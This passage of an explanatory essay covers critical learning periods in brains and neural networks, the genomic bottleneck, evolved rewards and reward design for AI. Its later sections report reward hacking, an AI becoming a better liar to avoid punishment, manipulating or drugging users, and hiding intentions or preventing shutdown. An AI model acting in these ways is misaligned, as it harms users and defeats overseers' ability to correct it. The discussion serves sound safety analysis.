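Even if the drop at about 18 is real, its cause might not be biological. Tenenbaum told MIT News that many people leave home and start full-time work or specialised study at that age, which could affect how quickly they learn a language. In *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, Vanhove (2013) concludes from two older datasets that second-language learning has no critical period. But Hartshorne and colleagues cite Vanhove's own demonstration that a precise answer requires thousands of people, far more than the earlier studies tested.

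A sharp drop at 17 or 18 would count against "less is more". Children's memories improve for years before that, so if the hypothesis is right, their ability to learn grammar should already have been falling. Newport described a roughly steady decline through childhood, but in final skill, which can fall simply because late starters have less time to learn. The gradual decline that van der Slik and colleagues found is easier to reconcile with her explanation.

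### Windows that nobody designed

A critical period in a person might look like part of an inherited schedule, but a window for learning can also close without any timer. In Elman's network, the change in the connection from unit j to unit i is

Δwᵢⱼ = η aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) eᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the units' activities, eᵢ is the error at unit i and η is the learning rate. Activities start close to 0.5, where aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) is 0.25. Learning tends to push them toward 0 or 1. At 0.99 the same factor is only about 0.01, so an equally large error changes the connection about 25 times less. The network becomes rigid because it has learned, whether or not what it learned was right.

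Image networks can also suffer lasting damage from a bad start. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille and colleagues (2017) trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. The networks never fully recovered, even when the learning rate stayed constant. The blurred images had trained them to do without fine detail. Starting with noise did less harm because noise contains no information about images. Achille and colleagues compare the noise result with animals reared in the dark, whose critical periods last longer.

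The result seems to conflict with the claim that early blur helps vision, although early blur could improve recognition of blurred or distorted pictures while worsening recognition of sharp ones. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, also found no advantage in starting with blurred faces, after accounting for the benefit of training on several levels of sharpness.

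Critical periods appear even in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically because each layer only multiplies and adds. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman et al., 2023) found that the periods depend on the network's depth, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information.

A small calculation shows why depth and competition matter. Suppose two eyes send the same signal by separate routes, and the strengths of the routes must add up to 1. In a shallow network, each route has one connection, and both connections grow by the same amount in response to an error. In a deeper network, each route has two connections in a row, both of strength w, so the strength of the route is w². Each connection then grows at the rate

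dw/dt = ηwe

where e is the error that remains. The stronger route grows faster because w appears on the right-hand side.

Suppose one eye has been closed for a while, so its route has a strength of 0.0025 and the other has 0.25. After the eye opens, both routes in the shallow network gain equally and finish at about 0.38 and 0.62. In the deeper network, they keep their original ratio and finish at about 0.01 and 0.99. Learning then stops because no error remains, and the eye that was closed never catches up. The same thing happened to Hubel and Wiesel's monkeys, though molecular brakes on plasticity also contributed.

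*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes the result in linear networks as winner-take-all competition caused by a deliberate defect in half of the network. This limits how far the result applies. A child who learns French before English has not had a defective start, and much of what the child knows about French helps with English.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* by training language models on one language and later on another. In people, a second language becomes harder to learn after early childhood, and a first language becomes harder to lose. The models did not show this pattern. The researchers could produce it by adding a regulariser, an extra term in the loss function, partway through training. This regulariser reduced the network's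 plasticity, as brain maturation might.

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods for language are not an inevitable result of statistical learning. They consider their findings consistent with an innate mechanism, but learning itself might still make the human brain less plastic, even though it did not have that effect on these language models.

People who learn their first language late provide a better test. If knowing one language is what makes the next one hard, someone who has never learned a language should still be able to learn one well later in life. Newport's evidence suggests the opposite, because final skill declines with starting age for first languages as well as second ones. Mayberry and Kluender (2017) also consider late first-language learning the clearer test, because second-language learners can use their first language as a scaffold.

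This is fairly strong evidence that the window depends partly on age, but it is not conclusive. A brain without language still learns other things, which could take over circuits that language would have used. Most people who grow up without early language are deaf children whose families did not sign, and they also missed much of the usual conversation and schooling. The evidence about premature babies and speech sounds also suggests that experience does not control all of the timing.

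### Where order pays

Presenting training examples in a particular order can help when the full data would mislead the learner or hide what it needs to learn first. Starting with grey images helped networks when colour was a misleading clue to which digit was shown, and starting with simple sentences helped Rohde and Plaut's networks when the embedded clauses were useless. An order does harm when the early examples support the wrong rule, as in Elman's example with two inputs. Order makes little difference when the learner already picks up simple patterns first, as most networks trained on ordinary sentences seem to do.

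The inherited timetable therefore explains how children learn to see more convincingly than how they learn grammar so efficiently. Evolution could fit a visual schedule to features of the world that hardly change, such as the usefulness of shape. For language, curricula have done little to reduce how much text networks need, and the human window for learning seems to stay open for more than a decade. The window's closing may mainly protect what a child has already learned, since people rarely lose a first language after childhood.

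Research on memory is the part of the timetable research most likely to change this assessment. Researchers could train identical transformers on the speech a child hears, giving some a full memory, some a short one, some a growing one and some a shrinking one. If the transformers with a growing memory learned grammar from fewer words than the others, Elman would have been right that the order matters, even if his original network demonstrated it poorly.

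## What a genome can carry, and what is easiest to evolve

Evolution had to pass on any innate knowledge, rewards or timetable through the genome, which has limited room. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possible forms and so takes two bits to record, which means the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Patel used a figure of 3 gigabytes when he interviewed Marblestone, but that allows eight bits per pair instead of two.

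Much of this DNA has no known function. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compares the genomes of mammals, estimated that natural selection has preserved about 11% of the human genome, or a little over 80 megabytes. That DNA serves the whole body, not only the brain. As Marblestone told Patel, people share many genes with yeast, because any cell needs them to get energy, recycle waste and divide.

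### The genomic bottleneck

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the amount of information in the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of which neurons connect to which would need

10¹⁴ × log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

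This is about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and its genome could store a full table of their connections about 2,000 times over. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that the genome of a large-brained animal must contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

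He thinks most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned. One of his examples is the burrows of deer mice, which differ greatly in length and complexity between closely related species. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because a small genome has room only for wiring rules that work in many situations. He argues that the human genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times larger than ours. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences, so it is weak evidence that evolution could easily have given humans more usable information.

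### Networks that work before training

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that is useful from the start. They used a small network to represent the genome and a larger one to represent the brain. Each neuron in the larger network had a label made of binary digits, much as real neurons carry different molecules on their surfaces. The small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate how strongly to connect them.

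The researchers trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, and then used the small one to rebuild the large one. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks recognised images without further training. Guessing would score 10% on either task.

| Task | Compression | Before training | Ordinary network after training |
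|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, an untrained network played almost as well as a trained one after 492-fold compression, and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. Results for Space Invaders were similar. A simulated cheetah could run on its first attempt after 4.9-fold compression, and its performance declined only modestly as compression increased.

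When the researchers shuffled the connections in the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so the small network had stored a specific pattern of connection strengths, not just a sensible range. Elman and colleagues would have to call this an innate representation. The photograph network, however, got only a head start, and then improved along the same path as a network that had begun with random connections.

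Some results support Zador's idea that a bottleneck preserves what is most general. Simulated cheetahs trained in the ordinary way often tumbled or slid along on their backs, while compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when gravity increased by half. Starting from a compressed network for photographs also helped with learning to read house numbers. But the digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

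These experiments show that compact rules for useful networks exist, but not that evolution could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent, which calculates how to change each number to reduce the error, and they fed the results of learning back into the genome, which real animals cannot do. The compression was also far below what a human brain would need, which SciTechDaily puts at 400,000-fold in its report on the study. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the smallest possible genome in this method grows very slowly as the network gets larger. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label.

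### Why size cannot decide

Patel suggested to Marblestone that rewards explain how such a small genome can build an intelligent animal. A reward function might take one line of code, so the genome could hold "a thousand lines like this" in little space. Marblestone agreed and added that Byrnes's predictors make the genome's instructions even more compact, because the learner extends each crude inborn cue by itself. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* similarly guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

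At 50 characters a line, a thousand lines take up 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the part of the genome that selection has preserved. Innate knowledge can also be that small. The network that recognised 94% of digits before training was built from a "genome" of 1,973 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. An inherited timetable might be smaller still, since changing a single gene was enough to delay the critical period or slow the maturing of synapses in mice.

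The count of lines also leaves out the detectors that many rewards depend on. Patel raised this problem himself. Marblestone accepted that the wiring would be complicated, and thought this was why so much of the genome, and so many of the brain's cell types, would go into the steering subsystem. A general learner could also need a lot of genetic information. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 learning algorithms would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts that ours has so many.

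The bottleneck therefore means that a genome cannot list the cortex's connections one by one. Core knowledge is still possible, because its defenders can propose compact rules that build an object system, just as Marblestone proposes compact rules for a reward system.

### Concepts that form in unpredictable places

Another argument, from *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022), concerns what the genome can connect to. It starts with a problem in AI. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is during training, but nobody can predict which parts of its network will represent trees. The programmer therefore cannot write code before training that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees.

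Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that the genome is in the same position. If people learn the concept of death, the neurons that represent it will not be in a predictable place, so the genome cannot connect them to fear. The same goes for thoughts about cheating, status or one's family. But the genome can use signals from the senses, because development puts the cells of the retina in a predictable place. It could build a detector for cute faces and connect that to a reward.

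Turner doubts that learned concepts always end up in roughly the same part of the brain, because people born blind organise their brains very differently yet care about other people as much as anyone does. The studies that Powell and colleagues reviewed weaken this objection. In blind people, the areas that usually handle faces responded to laughter and other human sounds, so some concepts may settle in more predictable places than Turner assumes. Even so, a region that usually handles faces is much easier for the genome to target than the few neurons that represent cheating.

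One commenter replied that evolution has solved the problem many times by what he called proxy matching, in which an inborn circuit only has to respond to roughly the right thing at the right stage of development. His main example was imprinting, which he explained much as Byrnes does. He pointed out that this method should fail when early life is unusual, as it does when chicks follow boxes.

Turner answered that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting does not show that the genome can find an abstract concept. He could not think of a sensory cue that would reliably pick out the idea of someone cheating. Byrnes's predictors offer a partial answer, because they locate the relevant neurons by learning. But a bodily or sensory event still has to start that learning, and it is hard to say what the event would be when someone is cheated.

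Another commenter said that evolution had built many control systems for hunger, danger and mating long before the cortex existed. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the state of the body, so their concepts become tied to those systems as they form. For example, the thought of a dangerous person with a weapon sets off the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older systems but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. He had first put the chance that the genome directly accesses such concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%.

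If the concepts are learned, Turner's argument is good evidence that inborn rewards must begin with simple cues, but it cannot show that the concepts are learned. If Spelke is right that an object system develops below the cortex in every newborn, that system has a predictable location, and the genome could connect rewards and fears to it. Innate knowledge would then make richer innate rewards possible.

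### How learning can guide evolution

Evolution may not be able to find by trial and error everything that a genome can store. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated animals whose brains had 20 possible connections. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set them, and an animal gained an advantage only if all 20 were right. Natural selection therefore couldn't favor animals that were nearly right, and had no effect until one happened to get every connection right.

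Hinton and Nowlan then let learning fill in the gaps. Each of an animal's 20 genes could make a connection, prevent it or leave it open as a switch. During its life the animal tried random settings of its switches, and it stopped if it found the right combination. If an animal has k switches and all its other genes are right, its chance of success in T tries is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵀ

With 1,000 tries, an animal that has to learn all 20 settings succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If its genes get ten right and leave ten open, it succeeds about 62% of the time. Having half the right genes is therefore an advantage, so selection favours them and they spread. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes learning as giving value to a set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Evolution solved the problem only when animals could learn, even though nothing they learned went back into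 their genes.

Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It can gradually turn a learned skill into an innate one, but selection weakens before the process is complete. An animal with five switches left to set almost always finds the right setting within 1,000 tries, so it gains little from having those connections built in.

The simulation also depends on an animal being able to recognise success, a requirement that Hinton and Nowlan mention only in a footnote. Otherwise the animal would not know when to stop changing its switches. This ability must evolve before learning can guide evolution. They suggest that some traits now specified by genes may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to achieve. In that case, rewards would have come first, and some innate knowledge would have evolved from them.

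Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. If partly correct wiring helps an animal, evolution can improve it step by step, with less need for learning. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that nobody knows how often problems like theirs arise in real evolution.

### Letting evolution choose the goals

Hinton and Nowlan built the ability to recognise success into their animals, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let it evolve. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two small networks. One scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed the same for life. The other controlled its actions and changed when that score rose or fell.

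Ackley and Littman did not specify what the creatures should consider good. Creatures with poor judgment died, and those with better judgment had offspring. Populations that inherited both networks and could learn survived longer than populations that inherited only their behaviour. The researchers argued that this was because a liking for plants is easier to evolve than the right movement for every position a plant might be in.

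In one very long run, selection at first preserved the genes for judging plants more strongly than the genes for approaching them. Later it preserved the genes for approaching them, as if instinct had taken over from learning. Hinton and Nowlan's footnote would lead one to expect this order. But in this simple world a single sensor could detect a nearby plant, whereas a real animal would also have to evolve the detector.

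The result also shows what an inborn reward adds to the senses. *Learning and evolution* explains that an animal receives sensory information all its life, but this information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution can turn some of it into signals that the animal uses to teach itself.

### Why the best reward may not be fitness

Although natural selection favours fitness, fitness itself would be a poor reward for an individual to learn from, because it would come too late, as Marblestone noted, and carry very little information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the second problem with a company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After years of decisions, the company receives a single bit of information, which cannot show whether it hired the wrong accountant or chose the wrong city. An individual has only one life,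 so it cannot learn from such results as evolution does, by comparing huge numbers of lives.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made this idea precise in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They defined the optimal reward function as

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over all the environments the agent might encounter. The best reward is the one that produces the highest average fitness, whether or not that reward resembles fitness.

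In one experiment, agents could get food by opening boxes, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. An agent rewarded only for eating had no reason to learn to open boxes until the food appeared. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so its young agents opened empty ones, which would look like play to an observer, and already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

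An added reward can make up for an agent's limitations. Suppose an agent can either eat one berry now or walk four steps to a bush with ten. It is short-sighted, and values a reward half as much for each step it has to wait. The ten berries are then worth only 10 × 0.5⁴, or 0.625, so it eats the single berry. If evolution adds a reward of 0.3 for each step along the path, the walk is worth about 1.19, and the agent gets ten berries. The added reward has to be the right size. Below 0.2 per step, it would not change the agent's choice, and above 5, the agent would do best to pace up and down the path and never eat.

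In 2010, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that rewards which differ from the real goal are useful because agents are limited, for example in how far ahead they can plan. An agent that cared enough about the future and could plan perfectly would not need such rewards. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as on the world, so a species that evolved better planning might need different rewards.

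*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), a later paper by Zeyu Zheng, Singh and others, replaced evolution with gradient descent. The researchers adjusted a reward function over many simulated lifetimes so that each new agent would do as well as possible over its whole life. In one world, the value of each object changed between lifetimes. The resulting reward encouraged agents to try the objects they were unsure about and then keep choosing the best.

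Zheng and colleagues also changed what each of the agents' actions did. The reward still helped new agents learn, but inherited behaviour no longer worked. Inherited rewards therefore have an advantage over inherited behaviour in animals, whose limbs and senses change over generations and as they grow. A larger body needs different muscle commands, but a reward for reaching food is still useful. The advantage over innate knowledge of the world is smaller, because facts such as the solidity of objects don't depend on the animal's body.

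More recent work has used the outer process to design the learning method as well. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a reinforcement learning rule that a computer had discovered from the experience of many agents. It outperformed rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. A process that only measures results can therefore find good ways of learning as well as good rewards. But this work also relied on gradient descent, so it is only weak evidence of how easily natural selection could do the same.

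### When fixed knowledge wins

Zador illustrates the choice between instinct and learning with two imaginary species. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are equally good as adults, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month. Learning can still be better if it leads to higher adult performance. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

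A simplified version of the survival model that Shuvaev and colleagues use makes the condition clearer. Suppose that responding wrongly to some problem kills a young animal with probability α each day, and that learning the right response takes L days. An animal with an inborn response survives if that response still suits the world, which has probability s. If it doesn't, the animal never improves and eventually dies. A learner also depends on something it inherited, since its reward must still point to the right goal. Call the probability of this q. The inborn response is better when

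s > q(1 − α)ᴸ

Suppose a predator has a 10% chance each day of killing an unprepared animal, and learning to avoid it takes 20 days. If the learner's reward is reliable, the right-hand side is about 0.12, so even an instinct with a fairly high chance of being out of date is worth having. If the animal is instead learning to find the best grove, over the same 20 days but with a daily risk of only 0.1%, the right-hand side is about 0.98, so an inborn map would have to be almost certainly correct to be worth having.

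A changing environment favours innate rewards over innate knowledge only if the goal is more stable than the means of reaching it. Sugar remains nutritious when fruit trees start growing in different places, so an innate liking for sweetness stays useful even after an innate map of where the fruit grows is out of date. If the sweet fruit became poisonous, the liking would mislead the learner too.

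The solidity and persistence of objects never change, so s is close to 1, and in this model an inborn object system is never worse than learning. How much better it is depends on the danger and on how long learning takes. A chick has to find its own food within days of hatching, and could gain a lot from understanding hidden objects at once. A human baby has parents to feed and carry it, so the same knowledge would save fewer lives. This is a reason to expect more innate object knowledge in chicks than in babies, although babies could have inherited it from ancestors whose young had to look after themselves.

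Innate grammar is less likely to have evolved, because word order and word endings can change within a few centuries, much faster than genes can adapt. An inborn rule for any one language would soon be wrong. Natural selection could build in only those features of grammar that stayed the same across languages for many thousands of years. A preference for listening to speech would have been useful throughout that time, whatever the rules of the local language.

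## Which inheritance would be harder for engineers to rebuild

Engineers don't have to fit an AI's starting knowledge into 80 megabytes of DNA, and they can copy a successful design exactly. But they can test far fewer designs than evolution did, and each test of a large model is expensive. Some things that were hard for evolution may therefore be easy for engineers, and vice versa.

"Harder" can mean several things:

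- Something is hard to specify if nobody can describe it precisely enough to program it.
- It is costly to find if engineers can get it only by trying many versions.
- It is hard to check if a bad version can pass for a good one.

These difficulties don't always go together. A safe's combination is only a few digits long and quick to check, but a thief might need thousands of attempts to find it.

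### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The Cyc project showed how hard it is to specify common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and its staff spent decades writing millions of facts, such as "every tree is a plant", in a language a computer could reason with. Cyc still never came close to a child's general understanding. People use so much knowledge without noticing it that they cannot list it all.

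Pretraining avoids this problem. Engineers specify only a loss function, usually the error in predicting the next word, and the network learns much of its common sense from a huge amount of human writing.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, before it has had time to learn how. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a network a useful starting point by training it to imitate documents from the internet, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution".

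Patel objected that evolution provides a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining fills a network with facts but also builds circuits that let it solve problems and learn from examples in its prompt. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects networks rely too much on memorized knowledge.

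Patel overstates the contrast, since a compact genome can also build a network that works before it learns anything. But he is right that pretraining provides much more content than a genome does. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 1,600 times the size of the human DNA that natural selection has preserved. Even at that size, the weights heavily compress the training text. Patel calculated that one such model, trained on 15 trillion words and parts of words, can store only about 0.07 bits for each.

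Pretraining works as a substitute for whatever evolution gives humans because the people who wrote the text already had it. Engineers can get much of the result this way without knowing whether babies need innate knowledge, which pretraining cannot show. Text is probably less useful for things people rarely describe, such as how firmly to hold an egg. Video may fill some of this gap, although video models still tend to lose track of hidden objects.

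Learned knowledge can also be wrong even when a network scores well. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Some hospitals had more cases, so this worked until the networks were given unfamiliar scans. But researchers could discover the mistake by testing the networks on new patients, because whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on the network or its training.

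### Building in surfaces

Some innate knowledge might be simple enough to specify. Tsao and Tsao (2021) showed in *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* that a program can separate and track objects without learning if its designers build in the assumptions that objects have smooth, textured surfaces with lighting that is constant over small areas, and that the viewer moves.

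To distinguish the edge of an apple from the edge of a sticker on it, the program compares two views from slightly different positions. On both sides of the sticker's edge, it can match the views by smoothly stretching one to fit the other. At the apple's edge, this works only on the apple's side, because the viewer's movement has uncovered or hidden a strip of background. The program can therefore find the boundary and determine which side the boundary belongs to.

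A round apple complicates this, because moving also reveals a little more of the apple. But when the viewer moves a small distance ε, the width of the new strip of background is proportional to ε, while the width of the new strip of apple is proportional to ε². When ε is 0.01, the strip of apple is roughly a hundred times narrower, so the program can still tell the sides apart.

The program tracks an object by linking patches of surface that overlap from one view to the next. The front and back of a horse look very different, but a chain of overlapping views connects them.

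This is good evidence that part of what Spelke calls the object system could follow from a few general assumptions. The evidence does not cover solidity, and a chain of overlapping views cannot by itself keep track of something that disappears completely for a while. Tsao and Tsao tested the program only on clear, computer-generated video. It is also uncertain whether infants perceive objects this way, since their own movement did not help the infants in Kellman and colleagues' experiment.

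The neuroscientist Doris Tsao, one of the two researchers, now has much more money to pursue these ideas. In December 2025 the Astera Institute announced that she would lead a neuroscience programme with over $600 million over ten years. Marblestone told Patel that her ideas could lead to vision systems that need less training, because their design would already include assumptions about surfaces and how they hide one another.

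Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* describes research on how the brain tracks objects and separates what an object is from where it is. Astera hopes this research will guide the design of AI. Engineers might then be able to copy some innate knowledge instead of inventing it. However, networks can already learn from ordinary video to group parts that move together, so a built-in object system would be worth the effort only if it saved a lot of data or worked more reliably.

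### Cheap to run, expensive to find

A timetable is usually the easiest kind of inheritance to write down. The developmental visual diet, for example, needs only a few curves and settings, and running it takes little computation. Finding a good schedule takes much more, because each trial requires a whole training run.

The number of possible schedules also grows very quickly with the number of cost functions. If 20 of the cost functions that Marblestone proposes could each start at any of five stages, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, schedules. Many would probably work about equally well, so engineers wouldn't need to try them all. But a company that can afford a hundred large training runs could try only a tiny fraction of them. It can test schedules on small models first, although the best one may be different for a larger model.

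Engineers have learned to give a network some knowledge before relying on rewards. Karpathy described Universe, an early OpenAI project in which agents tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents began by pressing keys and clicking almost at random, so they earned too few rewards to learn from. Engineers now start with a pretrained language model, which can already interpret much of what is on the page.

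Suppose a task takes ten correct clicks in a row. An untrained agent that makes the right click one time in 20 will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. A pretrained agent that is right half the time will succeed about once in a thousand, which is often enough for it to learn from the reward. Both agents have the same reward function, so the difference comes from the knowledge they start with.

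If engineers already have a good measure of the result, they can easily check a schedule by comparing the scores of networks trained on different schedules. They don't have to understand why one schedule works better.

### Byrnes's three kinds of drive

Byrnes divides the inborn rewards, or drives, that an AI could have into three groups in *Two subsystems*:

- Drives that a general intelligence needs in order to develop. These may include curiosity and an interest in people, language and technology.
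- Other human drives, such as hunger, disgust, awe and fear of spiders. This group also includes the social instincts that lead to love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness.
- Drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

Byrnes thinks the drives that intelligence needs may be fairly easy to build. Researchers already know a lot about artificial curiosity, and existing software can recognise human speech well enough to direct an AI's attention to it. The AI might need curiosity only at first. Once it has learned that new information is useful, it will look for information whenever a task, such as designing a solar cell, requires it. Byrnes admits that he doesn't really know which drives intelligence needs, and that they could turn out to be very hard to build.

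Byrnes expects social instincts to be much harder to rebuild, because nobody knows how the brain produces them. The relevant circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem could be extremely complicated. He thinks engineers also have less incentive to work them out, because an AI could be highly capable without social instincts. He points out that people with psychopathy, autism or schizophrenia can have very different social instincts but still have general intelligence.

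This evidence shows that intelligence doesn't require one particular set of social instincts, but it doesn't show that a child could become intelligent without any. Byrnes acknowledges that even people he calls high-functioning sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Marblestone suggests that social drives help people learn from those who know more and exchange skills with friends. If children need some of these drives to learn from their culture, the line between the drives needed for intelligence and other human drives is less clear than Byrnes suggests.

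An artificial drive to increase a bank balance would be the easiest to program, but the programmer would have precisely specified the wrong reward. Byrnes expects the drive to work until the AI becomes clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for a new field to study this problem. He illustrated how much rewards matter with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two rewards would make the same program very good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically spends only a few paragraphs on how to choose the reward.

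Byrnes also explains why an apparently good reward can fail. A reward function that punishes an AI for lying can punish only the lies it detects, so the AI can avoid punishment by becoming honest or by becoming a better liar. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that human social instincts show that some reward functions can produce agents that are not ruthless. Engineers would still have to work out how those instincts prevent ruthlessness.

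### How engineers make rewards

Rewards are difficult to design even for narrow tasks. A learner rewarded only for achieving the real goal often gets very little guidance, because every failed attempt earns nothing. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that experts usually replace such a reward with more frequent ones, which they adjust by trial and error.

Engineers often design reward functions badly. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple checks to reward functions from leading research on self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. A reasonable-looking reward could be dangerous. For example, if a car earns one point for each kilometre and loses 50 points for a crash, it will score higher by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 50 kilometres.

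Language models can take over much of the trial and error in designing rewards. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as computer code. Eureka tests the functions in a simulator and gives GPT-4 the results so it can improve them. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A successor called DrEureka also chooses the range of physical conditions to simulate, such as friction, so that skills learned in simulation work on real robots.

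Eureka makes it easier to find a reward, but people still have to provide a way to score the finished behaviour. That is fairly easy when the goal is a robot that runs quickly, but much harder when the goal is an AI that cares about people.

For goals that nobody can write as code, engineers often train a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give each answer a score, r. A common formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

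P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A's score is two points higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Engineers then train the AI to produce answers with high scores.

This removes the need to define a good answer, but the reward model may learn preferences that nobody intended. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI designed to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT mentioned them more often. OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models, and the habit spread.

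Another approach is to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes methods that infer the intended reward from a possibly faulty one, so that an AI can estimate when that reward is reliable. This could help in situations the designer did not foresee, but the AI still has to infer the designer's intentions correctly.

### Grounded rewards

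In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that AI relies too much on people judging actions in advance. They say an AI cannot discover a better strategy if the people judging it don't recognise that the strategy is better. They propose "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens as a result of the AI's actions. An expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would depend on whether someone enjoyed the cake.

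They suggest that another network could choose the reward to suit each user's goal. A simple version would add up measurements, g, with adjustable weights, w:

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

If a user wanted to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would help the network adjust the weights. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning in this way.

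Byrnes argues in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that a powerful AI could earn the fitness reward by drugging the user to sleep, attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or forcing the user to exercise. Reweighting the measurements would not help if every combination rewarded something harmful. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the AI a reason to manipulate or threaten the user.

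Silver has said that an AI that noticed people's distress could change its behaviour before it did serious harm, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Engineers already do something similar when they turn off an agent that misbehaves and correct its reward. Byrnes agrees that this works today, but he expects it to fail once an AI can plan far enough ahead to hide its intentions or stop people from turning it off.

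Byrnes's examples show that grounded rewards do not guarantee reliable control, but they do not prove that every combination is dangerous. The danger also depends on how well the AI can plan. Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, which might remove much of the incentive for elaborate schemes. But this would also stop the AI from making the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want.

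Even a perfect reward function might not produce the intended goals. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would strongly activate their brains' reward system. An AI could likewise learn to predict which plans are good, then act on those predictions to avoid or change its future rewards.

### What agents do with imperfect tests

The more strategies a system tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw in its reward. If one strategy in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a system that tries 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding such a strategy, while one that tries 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. If exploiting the flaw then produces a high score, training will make the system more likely to do it again.

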